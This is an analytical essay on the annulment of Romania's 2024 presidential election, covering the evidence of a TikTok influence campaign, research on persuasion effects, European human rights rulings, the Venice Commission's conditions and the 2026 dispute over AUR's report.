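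The jump from 3% to 23% is weaker evidence of a successful hidden campaign than it looks, because one would also expect it if pollsters had missed many of Georgescu's supporters, or if voters tired of the governing parties had settled on him late for their own reasons. Officials barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun, and George Simion won about 41% in the first round. Simion leads the nationalist Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR) and had promised Georgescu a role in power. Much of the demand for such a candidate evidently did not depend on one TikTok campaign in November. The comparison is imperfect, since anger at the annulment may have brought Simion votes.

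### What researchers have measured

Outside Romania, researchers have seldom found that covert campaigns move many votes. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) linked the survey answers of about 1,500 Americans to the posts in their Twitter feeds during the 2016 campaign. 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures to posts from a Russian troll farm, and they were mostly strong Republicans. Exposure had no meaningful relationship with changes in opinions or voting. The study covered one platform and one influence network, and it can't rule out small effects.

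Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found a similar result for ordinary campaigning in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). From 49 field experiments, they estimated that the average persuasive effect of campaign contact and advertising in American general elections is about zero. They did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party.

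The exception is important for Romania because Georgescu was barely known, had no party, and was one of more than a dozen candidates, two of whom would advance. Many voters could move to him without abandoning a lifelong loyalty, and they had to hear of him before they could choose him. A study of committed Republicans in 2016 provides little evidence about such voters. The 1% in the example above is therefore easy to believe, and a much larger figure is possible, but nobody has measured the actual figure.

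Experiments with AI persuasion have produced larger effects. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, conversations with a chatbot moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by around ten points. But those participants talked to the chatbot at some length and answered questions immediately afterwards, unlike someone who scrolls past a video a week before voting.

A researcher with TikTok's records could produce better evidence than either side has produced. The records show roughly where users are and when the suspicious accounts became active. If the boosted videos reached some towns much more than similar ones, the researcher could compare Georgescu's results in both groups. This would replace "evident" with a numerical estimate and an error range, though the estimate would still be uncertain because the algorithm tends to show political videos to people already inclined to like them.

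### The contrast with Bradshaw v. United Kingdom

The European Court of Human Rights considered the same uncertainty in July 2025, but in a complaint that a state had done too little. In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom*, three former members of Parliament argued that Britain had failed to investigate and counter Russian interference properly. The court accepted that a state may have to act if a hostile power threatens its voters' ability to express themselves freely. It found no violation because, although Britain had been slow at first, there had been serious inquiries and new legislation, and governments have wide discretion in choosing their response.

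The European Court of Human Rights also considered it difficult to assess how disinformation affects individual voters or an election result, which was one reason it did not require the United Kingdom to do more in *Bradshaw*. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled an election despite the same difficulty. The two rulings are legally compatible, because *Bradshaw* concerned the minimum a state must do and did not limit when an election may be annulled. But *Bradshaw* offers little support for treating an effect on the vote as obvious.

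### The Venice Commission's conditions applied to Decision 32

The Venice Commission listed conditions for annulment without applying them to Romania. Set beside the text of Decision 32, they give a mixed result.

| Condition | Decision 32 |
|---|---|
| A clear legal basis for a court that acts on its own initiative | The judges relied on a general duty to oversee presidential elections |
| A chance for affected candidates to submit arguments and evidence | The ruling records none |
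| Clearly established facts that prove significant violations | The judges relied mainly on the notes, plus Georgescu's declaration of zero spending |
| Reasons for thinking that the outcome may have been affected | The judges asserted a distortion and gave no figures |
| Annulment limited to the affected areas | The judges annulled the whole election, which suits a nationwide online campaign |

The condition about facts is the hardest to satisfy. The judges did not explain which paragraph of which note proved that a given video was paid advertising, or how they had ruled out that ordinary supporters posted it. The strongest point is the missing election labels, because Romanian law already required them and anybody could check a video for one. But the law requires labels only on election advertising, so a judge first has to establish that a video was advertising.

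The Commission found it hard to see how the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulment, since political claims generally fall under freedom of expression. It treated money and hidden sponsorship differently. Proof that Georgescu's videos were synthetic would therefore, on its own, have supported the ruling far less than evidence of payment, such as an invoice.

Considering the reversal of the 2 December decision, the Commission accepted in principle that new evidence can justify reopening a confirmed result. However, the defence council's statement, which mentioned TikTok and cyberattacks, was already public four days before that decision. The judges could cite the notes openly only from 4 December.

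### The challenges in court

Georgescu applied to the European Court of Human Rights on 16 December 2024. He argued that the annulment rested on unfounded accusations, that he had been unable to answer them and that he could not appeal. Three judges unanimously declared his application inadmissible in February 2025.

The European Court of Human Rights rejected Călin Georgescu's complaint about the annulment without examining the evidence. The right to free elections in the European Convention covers the choice of a legislature, and the judges found that the Romanian president, who can send a law back to Parliament only once, isn't part of the legislature. The right to a fair hearing covers civil rights and criminal charges, but standing for president is a political right. The judges rejected his remaining complaints, about free expression and association, because he gave no facts or arguments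 to support them, even though he had a lawyer. Politicians who cite the decision as approval of the annulment are mistaken, as are those who see it as a sign that the court had doubts.

In March 2025, before anybody had tested Decision 32, Romania's electoral bureau relied partly on it to refuse to register Georgescu for the rerun, and the Constitutional Court upheld the refusal. The court had made its findings in Decision 32 without a hearing and had not named him. The European Court had noted that the decision did not determine any criminal charge against him, which was one reason for denying him the protections of a trial. In most countries that the Venice Commission surveyed in 2009, a candidate whose violations caused an annulment could stand again.

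One Romanian judge set the annulment aside. Curtea de Apel Ploiești's *Sentința nr. 135* (2025) records that Gheorghița Popescu, a voter from Pucioasa, sued the Constitutional Court on 10 April 2025. She argued that the judges had met in secret, ignored their own deadline and had no power to open a case on their own initiative. Neither party attended the hearing on 24 April. The prosecutor objected that ordinary courts can't review a Constitutional Court ruling.

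The judge, Alexandru Vasile, rejected the objection because Popescu had described Decision 32 as an administrative act and a central public authority had issued it. This is a weak basis for jurisdiction because it lets a claimant's label decide which court may hear the case. Vasile admitted only written documents as evidence and annulled Decision 32 the same day. The High Court overturned his judgment the next day, on the prosecutors' appeal. Like the Strasbourg decision, the case settled who could review the annulment but not whether the accusations were true.

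### The dispute over the evidence in November 2026

On 23 November 2026, almost exactly two years after the first round, AUR presented a 436-page report called "How the vote of 9.4 million citizens was annulled". Rachieru (2026), in *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*, names Laura Gherasim, an AUR deputy who chairs a parliamentary committee on abuses and corruption, as its author. The report covers the court, the intelligence services, the TikTok campaign and the European Commission's role. Simion presented it with Gherasim, and the party sent requests to the Prosecutor General and to Parliament, according to Antipa (2026), in *AUR prezintă raportul privind anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*.

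The party's researchers had no access to classified information. They compared official documents, the declassified notes, institutions' replies and the court's earlier rulings. These sources are enough to criticise the reasoning in Decision 32, but they can't show what the services knew and withheld. AUR also offers a motive for the annulment. It notes that neither finalist represented the governing parties, and describes the accusation of Russian interference as a "common language" shared by several interests (quoted in Cristescu, 2026, *Raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor*). A motive to annul the election is compatible with good evidence for annulling it, so it doesn't help to decide whether the network existed.

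The Presidency replied the next day. According to Crangasu (2026), in *Administrația Prezidențială reacționează la raportul AUR privind anularea alegerilor*, it argued that the constitution gives the court full power to check that a presidential election is fair, and that the electoral statute only regulates requests from competitors. It conceded that the court's evidence was incomplete because there was no time for a full verification, but said later checks had confirmed the indications on which the judges relied.

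The Presidency also conceded that electoral law had gaps in guaranteeing the right of defence, and stressed that the ruling did not rest on foreign interference (Pușcaș, 2026, *Administrația Prezidențială răspunde raportului AUR privind anularea alegerilor din 2024*). Gherasim responded that the Presidency had confirmed her conclusions (Codruț, 2026, *Autoarea raportului AUR privind anularea alegerilor prezidențiale reacționează*). She has a point on procedure. If the evidence was incomplete and the candidates had no proper chance to answer it, two of the Venice Commission's conditions were not met, whatever the truth about the accounts.

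The Presidency's defence is strongest on urgency. The run-off was two days away, and a president elected through a manipulated vote might have been very hard to remove. Postponing the run-off for a few weeks would have given an expert time to examine TikTok's records, though it is unclear whether Romanian law let the judges do this. If the intelligence services turned out to be wrong, a postponement would have done much less harm than a cancelled election.

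The claim "later confirmed" needs more detail before an outsider can rely on it. TikTok's removal of 27,217 accounts supports the allegation of fake engagement. The tax authority's reported findings support the allegation of paid, unlabelled promotion, but they suggest that a rival party paid for it, which weakens the case on Georgescu's spending. Even if evidence gathered afterwards shows that the judges were right about a fact, it can't show that they had good grounds on 6 December. Georgescu has also had no Constitutional Court hearing at which to dispute the later evidence.

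Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Dan holds office because of the rerun and Simion lost that vote to him. Dan has promised his own report on the annulment, which AUR says is a year and a half late. Unlike AUR, he can ask the services for the account lists, the payment records and the results of the later checks. Publishing even the list of 25,000 accounts, with their dates of activity, would let researchers compare it with what TikTok removed.
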